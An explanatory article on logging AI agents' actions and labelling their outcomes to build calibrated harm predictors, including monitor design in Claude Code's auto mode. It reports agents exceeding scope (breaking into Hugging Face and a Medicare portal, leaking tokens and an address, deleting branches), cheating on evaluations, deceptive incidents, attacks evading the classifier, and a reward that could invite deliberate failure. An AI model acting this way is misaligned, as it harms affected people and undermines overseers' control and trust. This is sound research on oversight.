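# Learning from the recorded outcomes of AI agents' actions: prediction, calibration and feedback loops

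## Actions, outcomes and the loop between them

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that acts in an environment through tools. A coding agent runs shell commands and edits files; other agents send emails or pay invoices. Most agents work through long chains of steps, where each step depends on the results of earlier ones. An action is a single step that an agent proposes or carries out. The software around the agent commonly keeps a log of the actions the agent proposed, the decisions made about them and what followed.

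Such a log can be used to predict how an action will turn out. If one in twenty deletions of a certain kind went wrong last year, the next one probably carries a similar risk, and the software can stop it or ask a person first. But these predictions help decide which actions run, so they also affect what the log will contain later.

### Once round the loop

Suppose a developer asks an agent to free disk space, and the agent proposes to delete a folder of old backups. Before the command runs, a predictor estimates a 5% chance that the deletion will cause harm. The predictor may be a statistical model trained on past log entries, a language model with written instructions, or a table of past frequencies.

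The gate then lets the action run, blocks it or sends it to a person. Many gates also apply permission rules, which are standing instructions such as "run file reads without asking". These rules settle a large share of actions without any prediction.

If the deletion runs, its outcome is whatever it causes, whether or not anyone notices. Perhaps nobody needed the folder, or perhaps it held the only copy of a customer database. The log holds only an outcome label, a judgement such as "harm" or "no harm", which can be wrong, late or missing. If the gate blocks it, nobody learns what the deletion would have done, which statisticians call the selective labels problem.

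Finally, a person or an automatic process uses the labels to revise the predictor or a permission rule, and the revised version handles the next batch of actions. Acting on a prediction can change the outcomes (a performative effect), so the new batch may not resemble the old one.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, similarly describes the choice at each step as continuing, verifying by looking further, or escalating to a human. To inform that choice, he wants to estimate the probability that the agent's whole attempt at the task will succeed. He avoids scoring single steps as right or wrong because a long task usually has many acceptable routes. But an agent can complete the task and still delete the wrong database along the way, so anyone building a predictor has to decide early whether it should estimate the chance of task success or the chance of harm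 from a single action.

Banks and courts ran versions of this loop before AI agents existed. *Improving Consequential Decision Making under Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) takes loans and bail as its main cases. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, a court learns whether a defendant reoffends only after release, and the next model trains on those cases alone. A prediction can also help cause its own outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) points out that a bank may charge a higher interest rate to an applicant it rates as risky, and the extra burden can cause the default. Web companies also have incomplete records of outcomes. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) describes the logs of search engines, recommender systems and advertising systems as plentiful and easy to record but partial,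 since they contain feedback only on the choice the system made. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) used causal inference to predict the effects of changes to such a system, with the Bing search engine's advertising system as its example. Much of this work carries over to agents, but a blocked agent can propose another route within the same session, whereas a refused borrower may reapply months later.

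### A working gate: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and over time many stopped reviewing them closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a review by a second language model, the classifier, before actions run. It became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, and later on all plans.

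Many actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's current documentation sets out a fixed order in which the first matching step decides:

1. Permission rules that the user or the organisation has written (allow, ask or deny) apply at once, with some exceptions. Auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that covers every shell command, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip review.
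2. Read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory run without review, apart from edits to certain protected files and the first read outside that directory.
3. Almost everything else, chiefly shell commands and network operations, goes to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple lookups such as file reads) and the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose because an agent could write a persuasive justification for a bad command. It withholds tool results because a web page or file could contain planted instructions meant to hijack whatever model reads it. As a result, the classifier cannot always tell where the agent got its information. If an agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name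 in a query or invented it. Claude Code now supplies some of the missing information. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, it checks whether any such work exists and passes the answer to the classifier.

The classifier allows or blocks an action according to rules written in ordinary prose. Anthropic's configuration guide separates hard denials, which no user message can override, from soft denials, which the user can override by naming the exact action. To authorise a force-push (a command that overwrites shared history), for example, the user has to ask for the branch to be force-pushed, not just for the repository to be cleaned up.

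According to Anthropic's March 2026 description, the classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no check that is biased towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower second stage, which generates reasoning before giving a verdict. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full pipeline blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The 17% is a rough figure because it represents only about nine actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but mistaken something the user had typed earlier for consent.

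When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule, and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. If an unattended run has nobody to ask, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with its other work. If the classifier returns no usable answer, Claude Code denies the action.

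In Anthropic's accounts, people revise the classifier. The company keeps an internal log of incidents, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, and another in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared cluster. Its 52 test cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards, and engineers tuned the classifier's first pass against them. Later, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied attacks that had got past the classifier. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, and the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

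Auto mode therefore has error rates but produces no probabilities that anyone could check. A yes-or-no answer does not distinguish a 3% risk from a 30% one. A gate that weighs the inconvenience of an interruption against the harm of an accident needs that distinction.

### An invented month of 10,000 actions

In an invented example, one company's agents propose 10,000 actions a month. Of these, 9,000 are routine, such as running tests, and 1,000 are deletions. The true harm rate, meaning the share of actions that would cause harm if they ran, is 0.1% for routine actions and 5% for deletions. If every action ran, the company could expect 9 harmful routine actions and 50 harmful deletions, for a total of 59, or 0.59% of all actions. Deletions make up a tenth of the actions but about 85% of the harmful ones. The company does not know these rates and has to estimate them from its log.

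Suppose a review by a person costs 2 dollars and a harmful action costs 100 dollars on average. If the reviewer catches every harmful action, review pays for itself when the probability of harm exceeds 2%. That assumption is generous, judging by Anthropic's study of human testers. Reviewing all the deletions would cost 2,000 dollars and prevent 5,000 dollars of harm, while reviewing the routine actions would cost 18,000 dollars and prevent 900 dollars of harm. The gate should therefore send only the deletions to a person, which requires a predictor that assigns them a probability of harm above 2% and assigns routine actions a probability below it.

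### Calibration and three ways to score a predictor

A predictor is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example that about 30% of the cases to which a model assigns a probability of 0.3 should turn out as predicted. If a calibrated predictor gives each of the 1,000 deletions in the invented month a 5% chance of going wrong, about 50 should go wrong. The outcome of a single deletion can't show whether the 5% was right, because calibration is a property of groups of predictions.

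The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0. Lower is better. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) dealt with weather forecasts. If deletions have a predicted and actual harm rate of 5%, the squared difference is 0.9025 when harm follows and 0.0025 when it does not, so the average over all deletions is 0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0475. For routine actions at 0.1%, the average is about 0.001. Routine actions make up 90% of the month's actions and deletions 10%, so the month's score is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.0475, or about 0.00565. If the true probability is p and the prediction is c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The first term is due to chance, and no predictor using the same information can remove it. The second term is zero only when c equals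 p, so predicting the true probability gives the best expected score.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration alone. It sorts predictions into groups of similar value, takes the gap in each group between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A predictor that states a tenth of the true rates, 0.01% for routine actions and 0.5% for deletions, has gaps of 0.09 and 4.5 percentage points. Its ECE is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.53 points, or 0.0053. That looks small for a predictor that understates every risk tenfold, because the many routine actions dilute the error on deletions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) also defines maximum calibration error for high-risk uses, which is the largest gap in any group, here 4.5 points.

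The measured calibration error also depends on how predictions are grouped. Both Hathidara and *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), which scores agents' stated chances of completing a task, use ten groups. With ten groups of equal width, every prediction in the invented month would fall in the lowest group, 0 to 10%, where an overestimate for routine actions could cancel an underestimate for deletions. Chance also adds noise. Even if the true rate is exactly 5%, the number of harmful deletions in a month will often differ from 50 by about seven. The preferred name in *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, is "estimated calibration error" because the figure always comes from a finite sample.

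AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The invented month has 59 harmful and 9,941 harmless actions, which make 586,519 harmful-harmless pairs. A predictor that scores deletions higher than routine actions correctly ranks the 449,550 pairs that contain a harmful deletion and a harmless routine action. Another 128,419 pairs are ties between two actions of the same kind. The AUROC is (449,550 + 64,209.5) / 586,519, or 0.876.

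### Why good ranking is not good calibration

The table compares three predictors for the invented month. ECE is calculated with each distinct predicted value as its own group. The last column applies the 2% threshold for human review.

| Predictor | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Deletions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates: 0.1% and 5% | 0.00565 | 0 | 0.876 | 1,000 |
| One rate for everything: 0.59% | 0.00587 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
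| A tenth of the true rates: 0.01% and 0.5% | 0.00585 | 0.0053 | 0.876 | 0 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every probability by ten leaves it unchanged. But no deletion then reaches the gate's threshold, so all 50 harmful ones run. The predictor that gives 0.59% to everything is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish a deletion from a test run. The Brier score penalises both faults, but harm is so rare here that the two useless predictors score only about 0.0002 worse than the useful one.

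Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on how the gate uses the predicted probability. If the company has staff to review 1,000 actions a month and picks the riskiest, ranking is enough, and the predictor that understates every probability tenfold would still pick the right ones. A gate that uses a fixed threshold or multiplies the probability by a cost also needs calibration.

Agents' estimates of their own success can be recalibrated and still rank attempts poorly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked other agents built on the same models how likely each result was to be correct. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but 35% of attempts succeeded, and the ECE was 0.42. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from the stated probabilities to the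 observed results, reduced the ECE to 0.01. Because the curve is increasing, it did not change the order of the scores, which was poor. The AUROC was 0.58, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The corrected probabilities would therefore be right on average but give a gate very little help in choosing which work to check.

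## What the log records and how outcomes are labelled

The scores for the invented month depend on knowing which of the 10,000 actions caused harm. A real company has only its log, and both the entries and their labels can be misleading.

### The fields of a record

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) described a Microsoft service that learned from its own past choices, such as which article to put at the top of a news page. For each choice it stored the context, the action, the reward (such as whether the reader clicked) and the propensity, which is the system's probability of picking that action. An agent's log needs more fields because a proposed action must pass a gate before it is carried out. The table shows a possible record for deleting old backups.

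| Field | Entry for the backup deletion | What is impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The user's request and the folder's contents before the command | Training a predictor on what was known at the time |
| Proposed action | The exact command | Telling the deletion of one folder from the deletion of a disk |
| Score at the time | 5% chance of harm | Checking the calibration of the predictor in use |
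| Versions | Agent, predictor and permission rules | Tracing a change in the harm rate to an upgrade |
| Decision | Sent to a person, who approved it | Separating the gate's judgement from the person's |
| Propensity | 0.9 for sending it to a person | Estimating how a different gate would have done |
| Execution | Ran to completion | Separating harmless actions from actions that never ran |
| Effects | 14 gigabytes removed, no other copy found | Relabelling the action if the definition of harm changes |
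| Label and its source | "Harm", from a support ticket | Correcting for the typical errors of that source |
| Date of labelling | 41 days after the action | Allowing for harm that nobody has discovered yet |
| Session | A link to the steps before and after | Tracing harm that several steps caused together |

The log has to store a copy of the context made before the action runs. On Microsoft's MSN news site, separate processes could update readers' browsing histories and click statistics, so the data available for learning could differ from the data behind the original choice. An agent's log can have the same problem. If it stores only the name of a folder the agent deleted, an analyst who looks for the folder a month later will find nothing. If it stores the number of remaining copies, counted after the deletion, a predictor trained on that number may do very well in testing, but the number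 won't be available when a prediction is needed before the next deletion.

MSN's editors sometimes pinned a breaking story in place, which could override the system's choice. Agarwal and colleagues note that typical systems record only the override. Similarly, if a developer approves a deletion that the gate had sent for review, and the log records only "allowed", the developer's decision looks like the gate's.

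Propensity is informative when the gate makes some of its choices at random. For example, if the gate lets a random tenth of deletions run, each one that runs can represent ten deletions.

Infosecurity Magazine recommends that a policy layer outside the agent's model authorise each action and record the decision, along with the policy version, the inputs and any human approval. It also recommends recording the origin of whatever the agent read before acting, since a document or a message from another agent can influence what it does next. Companies can test their records by picking one consequential action from last week and trying to establish which agent took it, what that agent could do, why the action was allowed and what influenced it. A log kept only to satisfy a legal duty may not contain enough information to establish all of this.

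### A log that the agent writes itself

Agno's *Decision Logs*, a documentation page for a framework for building agents, shows a design that can't support prediction. The log contains only the decisions the agent chooses to record. In the sample program, an agent acting as an engineering advisor is asked whether a billing service should use Postgres or DynamoDB as its database, and it logs its recommendation and reasoning. In a later session, the user reports that the migration to Postgres went smoothly, and the agent adds this report to the earlier entry as the outcome.

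That may be enough to remind an advisor of its past advice, but we can't use it to estimate a harm rate. Suppose the agents in the invented month log only the 100 deletions they consider risky, and 20 of these cause harm. Users report back on half of the harmful ones and a tenth of the harmless ones, which makes 10 reports of harm and 8 of success. The harm rate for deletions in the log is 56%, but the true rate is 5%. The log also misses the other 30 harmful deletions, which looked ordinary to the agents, although they would be the most useful for training a predictor. If users mostly reported successes, the same log could show a rate near zero.

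The software around the agent can fix this by writing a log entry for every proposal at the moment of the decision. In Microsoft's service, the component that made the choice called the logger immediately, and the logger added the reward to the entry later.

### Exit codes, tests and rollbacks

Even a complete log holds only labels for outcomes. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish the outcome people care about from the recorded proxy that a model learns to predict. A health service may care about medical need but train its model on the cost of care, because costs are in its files. A decision can also make the proxy less accurate, as when enrolling a patient in a treatment programme raises costs while improving the patient's health. A gate may affect labels too. If a person has reviewed a deletion, someone remembers it, so any harm is more likely to be logged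 than harm from a deletion nobody reviewed.

The easiest label to collect is the exit code, a number that a command returns when it finishes. Zero normally means no error, but a command can return 0 and still do harm, for example by deleting the only copy of a customer database. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts traditional programs, which throw an exception at the point of failure, with agents, which can fail silently and produce wrong or unsafe output. A nonzero code doesn't always indicate an error either, since some search commands return 1 when they find nothing.

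Automated tests check more, but only what their authors thought of, and an agent can pass a test without doing the task. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, judged more than 100 solutions in capability evaluations to be cheating, according to its collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents*.

A rollback, in which someone undoes a change, is better evidence that something went wrong, but developers also roll back harmless changes, for instance when plans change. Nobody can roll back a sent email or a leaked password, so this label is missing for some of the worst outcomes.

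### Complaints and incident collections

In September 2026, Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard belonging to the technology reviewer Matt Robb and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Mint reports that Robb had chosen "Always" on a permission prompt but thought Muse would still ask him to approve offers. Meta denied any breach of its privacy controls and promised to make the prompt clearer. A company that labels outcomes by complaints would record the sale as harm, while one that labels them by permissions would record it as authorised. The company therefore has to decide beforehand whether "harm" includes actions that the user permitted by mistake. Complaints also miss any problem that the user doesn't notice, doesn't connect with the agent or doesn't bother to report.

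Incident collections gather the more serious cases. METR's collection has 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, picking the most interesting cases after a quick review. Another 24 come from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes about its models), and companies shared the other two anonymously. Each incident has scores for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope) and deception. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, sets the exact scores.

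These 44 cases can't give a harm rate because nobody counted the actions they came from. The large share from Anthropic's documents may reflect how much the company publishes rather than how its models behave. The collection leaves out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and because it focuses on deliberate acts, it excludes accidents such as a misread instruction. METR also warns that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or unnoticed. No agent in the 44 cases took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44. But a case in which an agent did erase the evidence would probably never have entered the collection.

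In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR has since asked AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In a statement reported by Satter for Reuters, OpenAI said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by AI models.

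### AI graders

A company can also have a language model read the log and judge each session. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested an agent that takes food and drink orders with a Singapore coffee brand. In *Catching One in Five*, they compared automatic grading of its conversations with human reading of every transcript. In one batch, automatic grading caught two of the nine recurring faults that people found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it passed every conversation, but people confirmed 23 defects.

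Many of the missed faults involved several turns. One test customer mentioned a dairy allergy and confirmed the order in the same message, so the agent needed to check the items already in the cart for dairy. A grader that scores only the tone of the latest reply can't detect that the agent skipped this check.

Yet the grader had often recorded the problem. Across 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them concerned the confirmation step or the cart. Its scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and the grader filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. These scores did not affect the final verdict anyway, because a conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A log that stores the grader's raw notes as well as its verdicts would at least let someone relabel the conversations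 later.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately included many difficult conversations in the test, so they expect the automatic verdict to catch relatively more defects in ordinary traffic. Human reviewers also make mistakes. When two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations, one flagged 15 as defective and the other flagged 9, with 8 flagged by both.

Anthropic used a model to grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. The model separately scored the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Separate scores suit cases like the keyboard sale better than a single label does. But Anthropic reports no error rates for this grader, the percentages apply only to flagged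 sessions, and users who choose auto mode may give their agents different work.

### Flags that turn out to be ordinary work

The data company Snowflake reviewed 610 internal sessions that its detector of dangerous agent activity had flagged. Reviewers examined the original requests, the agents' actions, evidence of authorisation and the results. They confirmed 21 detections, classed 2 as candidates, marked 26 as needing more context and found that the other 561 sessions were authorised engineering or security work.

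Anyone who used the flag as a harm label would therefore have been wrong about 92% of the time, even if all 28 undecided sessions turned out badly. Much of the legitimate work, such as security reviews and permission checks, involved steps similar to those of an attack, and the detector's confidence was a poor guide to which sessions were legitimate. Some of the 21 confirmed cases were blocked attempts, so not all of them are harmful outcomes.

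The review also can't show how many dangerous sessions the detector missed, because Snowflake looked only at flagged sessions. The company cites this as a reason not to treat the figures as the detector's accuracy in production. To estimate the misses, reviewers would also have to read a random sample of unflagged sessions.

### What an approval is worth

Approvals are the most common human labels, since manual mode prompts users for them dozens or hundreds of times a day. An approval does not necessarily mean that the person judged the command safe. Anthropic tested how reliable these judgements are, but it both sells Claude Code and wrote the report, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

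The 1,053 participants in the coding study were paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

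The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers caught 6 that it let through. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers may be more careful when their own work is at risk. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier figure, that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, comes from a different test.

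Suppose that 1% of commands are dangerous, that users reject 3% of prompts, the rate Anthropic observes in practice, and that they catch dangerous commands as often as the testers did. Of 10,000 commands, 100 are dangerous, and users reject about 14 of these. The other 86 are among the 9,700 commands they approve, so about 0.9% of approved commands are dangerous, compared with 1% of all commands. Rejections are a little more informative, since about 14 of the 300 rejected commands, or about 5%, are dangerous. Users rejected the other 95% for some other reason.

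Users do scrutinise some decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. But a rejected plan may simply be a poor solution, so rejection isn't a good label for harm either.

### Correcting a harm rate for label error

A company that knows how often its labels are wrong can correct the overall rate. A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful actions that it labels as harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless actions that it labels as harmless. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the observed rate combines correct detections and false alarms:

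observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders and estimates their sensitivity and specificity from a sample whose true labels are known.

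Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.99 labels 30 of 1,000 deletions (3%) as harmful. The corrected rate is (0.03 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.49, or about 4.1%. So about 41 deletions were harmful, and the grader caught about 20 of them. The other 10 or so it labelled harmful were false alarms among the 959 harmless deletions. The formula can't be used to identify which labels are wrong, so a predictor trained on the individual labels still learns from the incorrect ones.

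The correction is unreliable when harm is rare. Routine actions in the invented month have a true harm rate of 0.1%, so almost every harm label on them is a false alarm. If the company assumes a specificity of 0.99 when it is really 0.985, the formula returns 1.1%, which is eleven times the true rate. Estimating the specificity from a sample of 400 harmless actions still leaves a standard error of about half a percentage point. Sensitivity is harder to measure because a random sample of 1,000 actions from that month would contain only about six harmful ones.

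The formula also requires a reasonably good grader. Its denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random, and the method assumes a grader that does better than guessing (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the variance of the corrected rate grows in proportion to 1/J², so halving J roughly doubles the margin of error. User rejections, treated as harm labels in the example above, have a J of only about 0.11. Their specificity is about 0.971, and a company that assumed 0.98 would calculate a harm rate of 8.6% instead of the true 1%.

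If the grader reports no harm, the corrected rate is zero or negative, whatever the true rate. This happened with the 100 conversations in which Zhang and colleagues confirmed 23 defects. When a grader has poor sensitivity, an observed rate of zero gives no information about the true rate, which can only be estimated from independent human labels.

A grader's error rates measured on one model may also be wrong for another. Fiedler had two AI graders mark answers by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, it could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. A company that replaces its agent but keeps the grader's old error rates risks the same mistake.

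PPI++ avoids this by starting from human labels for the new agent. It takes the harm rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it for the difference between the grader's harm rate on the whole log and its rate on that sample. If people find harm in 4% of the sample, and the grader flags 3% of the sample but 3.5% of the log, the full adjustment gives 4.5%. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ was much more stable than the shared correction, but it generally needs new human labels for every agent.

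### Labels that arrive late

Labels can also be wrong because nobody has discovered the harm yet. Suppose that 5% of deletions cause harm and that half of the harms still undiscovered are found every 30 days. The recorded harm rate would then be about 0.7% for week-old deletions, 2.5% for 30-day-old ones and 4.4% for 90-day-old ones. Recent deletions therefore look safer than they are. After one week, a new version of the agent that is no better than the old one could appear to have reduced harm by more than 80%, if its deletions are compared with the old version's 90-day-old ones.

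Dividing the observed rate by the share of harms that normally surface by a given age corrects it. If half have normally surfaced by then, an observed rate of 2.5% becomes 5%. This works only if new kinds of harm surface as quickly as old ones did. The service that Agarwal and colleagues built waited a fixed time before passing any record to the learner, because fast feedback can distort the learner's data. For example, quick clicks on "clickbait" articles could temporarily bias a system towards those articles. With agents, the distortion may favour the more dangerous actions, since a failed command shows up in seconds while a data leak can stay hidden for months. A long wait reduces the distortion but leaves the predictor with older data.

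In one recent case, a report of harm took twelve weeks to reach the organisation affected. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. Staff there saw the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach (*OpenAI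 agent hacks Australian government health portal*, Cyprus Mail, 2026).

A log that closed its labels after 30 days would still have this action labelled "no harm". By contrast, Infosecurity Magazine reports that when an agent under evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute began sending unusual traffic out of a test system, monitoring detected it and staff contained the incident within an hour. The delay before harm is discovered depends so much on who is watching that a delay measured for one kind of harm may not apply to another. The log should also keep earlier labels when new ones arrive. Snowflake requires its reviewers to give a reason for every verdict and adds new verdicts without overwriting old ones.

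### Harm spread over many steps

For some harms, no single action is the right one to label. Suppose an agent exports a customer table to a temporary folder to draw a chart, makes another folder public so a colleague can see the chart, and then tidies up by moving the temporary files into the public folder. A reviewer who saw only one of these steps would probably approve it, but the customer table is now on the internet. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes this as a mismatch of levels: users authorise a task and safeguards check single operations, while the harm comes from the whole sequence. An approval record could therefore contain 47 approvals without showing what they led to.

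If the company labels every step in the session as harmful, ordinary exports enter the training data as dangerous actions. If it labels only the last step, the predictor may learn to treat moving files as risky. Researchers on failure attribution look instead for a decisive step. *DeFA* (2026) uses a language model to check, for each suspect step, whether a correct alternative was feasible and would have turned failure into success. All three steps in the invented example could pass that test. DeFA then compares how directly each one explains the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the failing step as the earliest one whose error ultimately caused the failure, which may not be the step DeFA selects. Such labels are costly and often ambiguous even for human annotators, according to *Can Failed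 Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

Current language models often misidentify the step that caused a failure. Zheng and colleagues tested them on Who&When, a benchmark of logs from agent systems that had given a wrong final answer. On short logs, which average 9 steps, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, identified the failing step in 52% of cases. On long logs, which average 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 39%, ahead of the newer Opus 5 with 36%. All the long-log scores are multiples of 1/28, so these two models probably differ by a single log. *FALAT* (2026), a specialised method that follows the dependencies between steps, reached 46% on short logs and 29% on long ones, using different underlying models. These tests concern wrong answers, and finding the step that caused harm may be easier or harder.

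Some models' internal activations appear to contain more information about the failing step than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the activations of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and the classifiers found the failing step in 48% of short logs. When asked directly, the model found it in 14% with the best of three ways of asking. But training the classifiers requires logs in which someone has already identified the failing step, and few companies have those.

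A company can avoid much of this difficulty by labelling whole sessions, as Snowflake does when it combines its findings into one result per session. But a gate still has to decide on one action at a time. To use session labels, its predictor has to take earlier steps into account, because moving the temporary files was dangerous only after the agent had put a customer table among them.

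## Training a predictor on past outcomes

A predictor trained on a labelled log can estimate whether the next action will do harm, whether the whole task will succeed, or what state the world will be in after the action, and each of these targets needs a different label.

| Target | Label it needs | Label for the backup deletion | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from this action | A judgement of every step | "Destroyed the only copy" | Costly, and reviewers disagree about the step |
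| Success of the whole task | One result per attempt, copied to all its steps | "Disk space freed" | Good steps in failed attempts get bad labels |
| The next state | Whatever the environment returned | "Folder gone, 14 gigabytes free" | Nobody has judged whether the new state is harmful |

Labeling the next state takes almost no extra work because the log already contains the result of each action. But *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that predicting a state is different from predicting a risk. Even if a model correctly predicts that a folder will disappear, the gate still needs a rule to decide whether that matters.

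Task success is also easy to label when a task has a clear end. But success depends on everything the agent does later, and a stronger agent might recover from a mistake that a weaker one can't. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) also uses the whole attempt as its unit, and criticises existing methods because they estimate confidence from the final action alone.

### Confidence trained on the final outcome

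Hathidara trains the agent itself to predict whether it will succeed. The method has four steps:

1. At each step, the agent writes its next action and then a number from 0 to 100, which is its stated chance that the attempt will eventually succeed.
2. The attempt ends in success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0).
3. Every step inherits this result as its label, even a sensible step in an attempt that failed later.
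4. Each step earns a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated chance as a fraction. Training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely.

The reward is one minus the Brier score of a single prediction. If the agent states a probability c and the true probability is p, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², so the agent maximises it by stating the true probability. For example, if 30% of attempts that reach a certain point succeed, an agent that states 30% at that point receives 0.79 on average, while one that states 0% receives 0.70 and one that states 90% receives 0.43.

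Some similar-looking rewards encourage the agent to misstate its probability. With 1 − |c − Y|, the expected reward in the same example is 0.7 − 0.4c, so the agent does best by stating 0%. Hathidara tested this reward in a simulated web shop, where it ranked steps about as well as the squared version (AUROC 0.84 against 0.86). But AUROC measures only ranking, so it can't show whether the stated probabilities were honest.

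The term p(1 − p) creates a different problem because it is zero when the outcome is certain. An agent could get more reward by failing on purpose and predicting the failure. To prevent this, Hathidara also rewards success when he trains the agent on live tasks. For an agent that reports its confidence honestly, the two expected rewards add up to p + 1 − p(1 − p), or 1 + p². This total rises with p, so failing on purpose lowers the expected reward. In his main live tests, the success rate stayed at about 20%.

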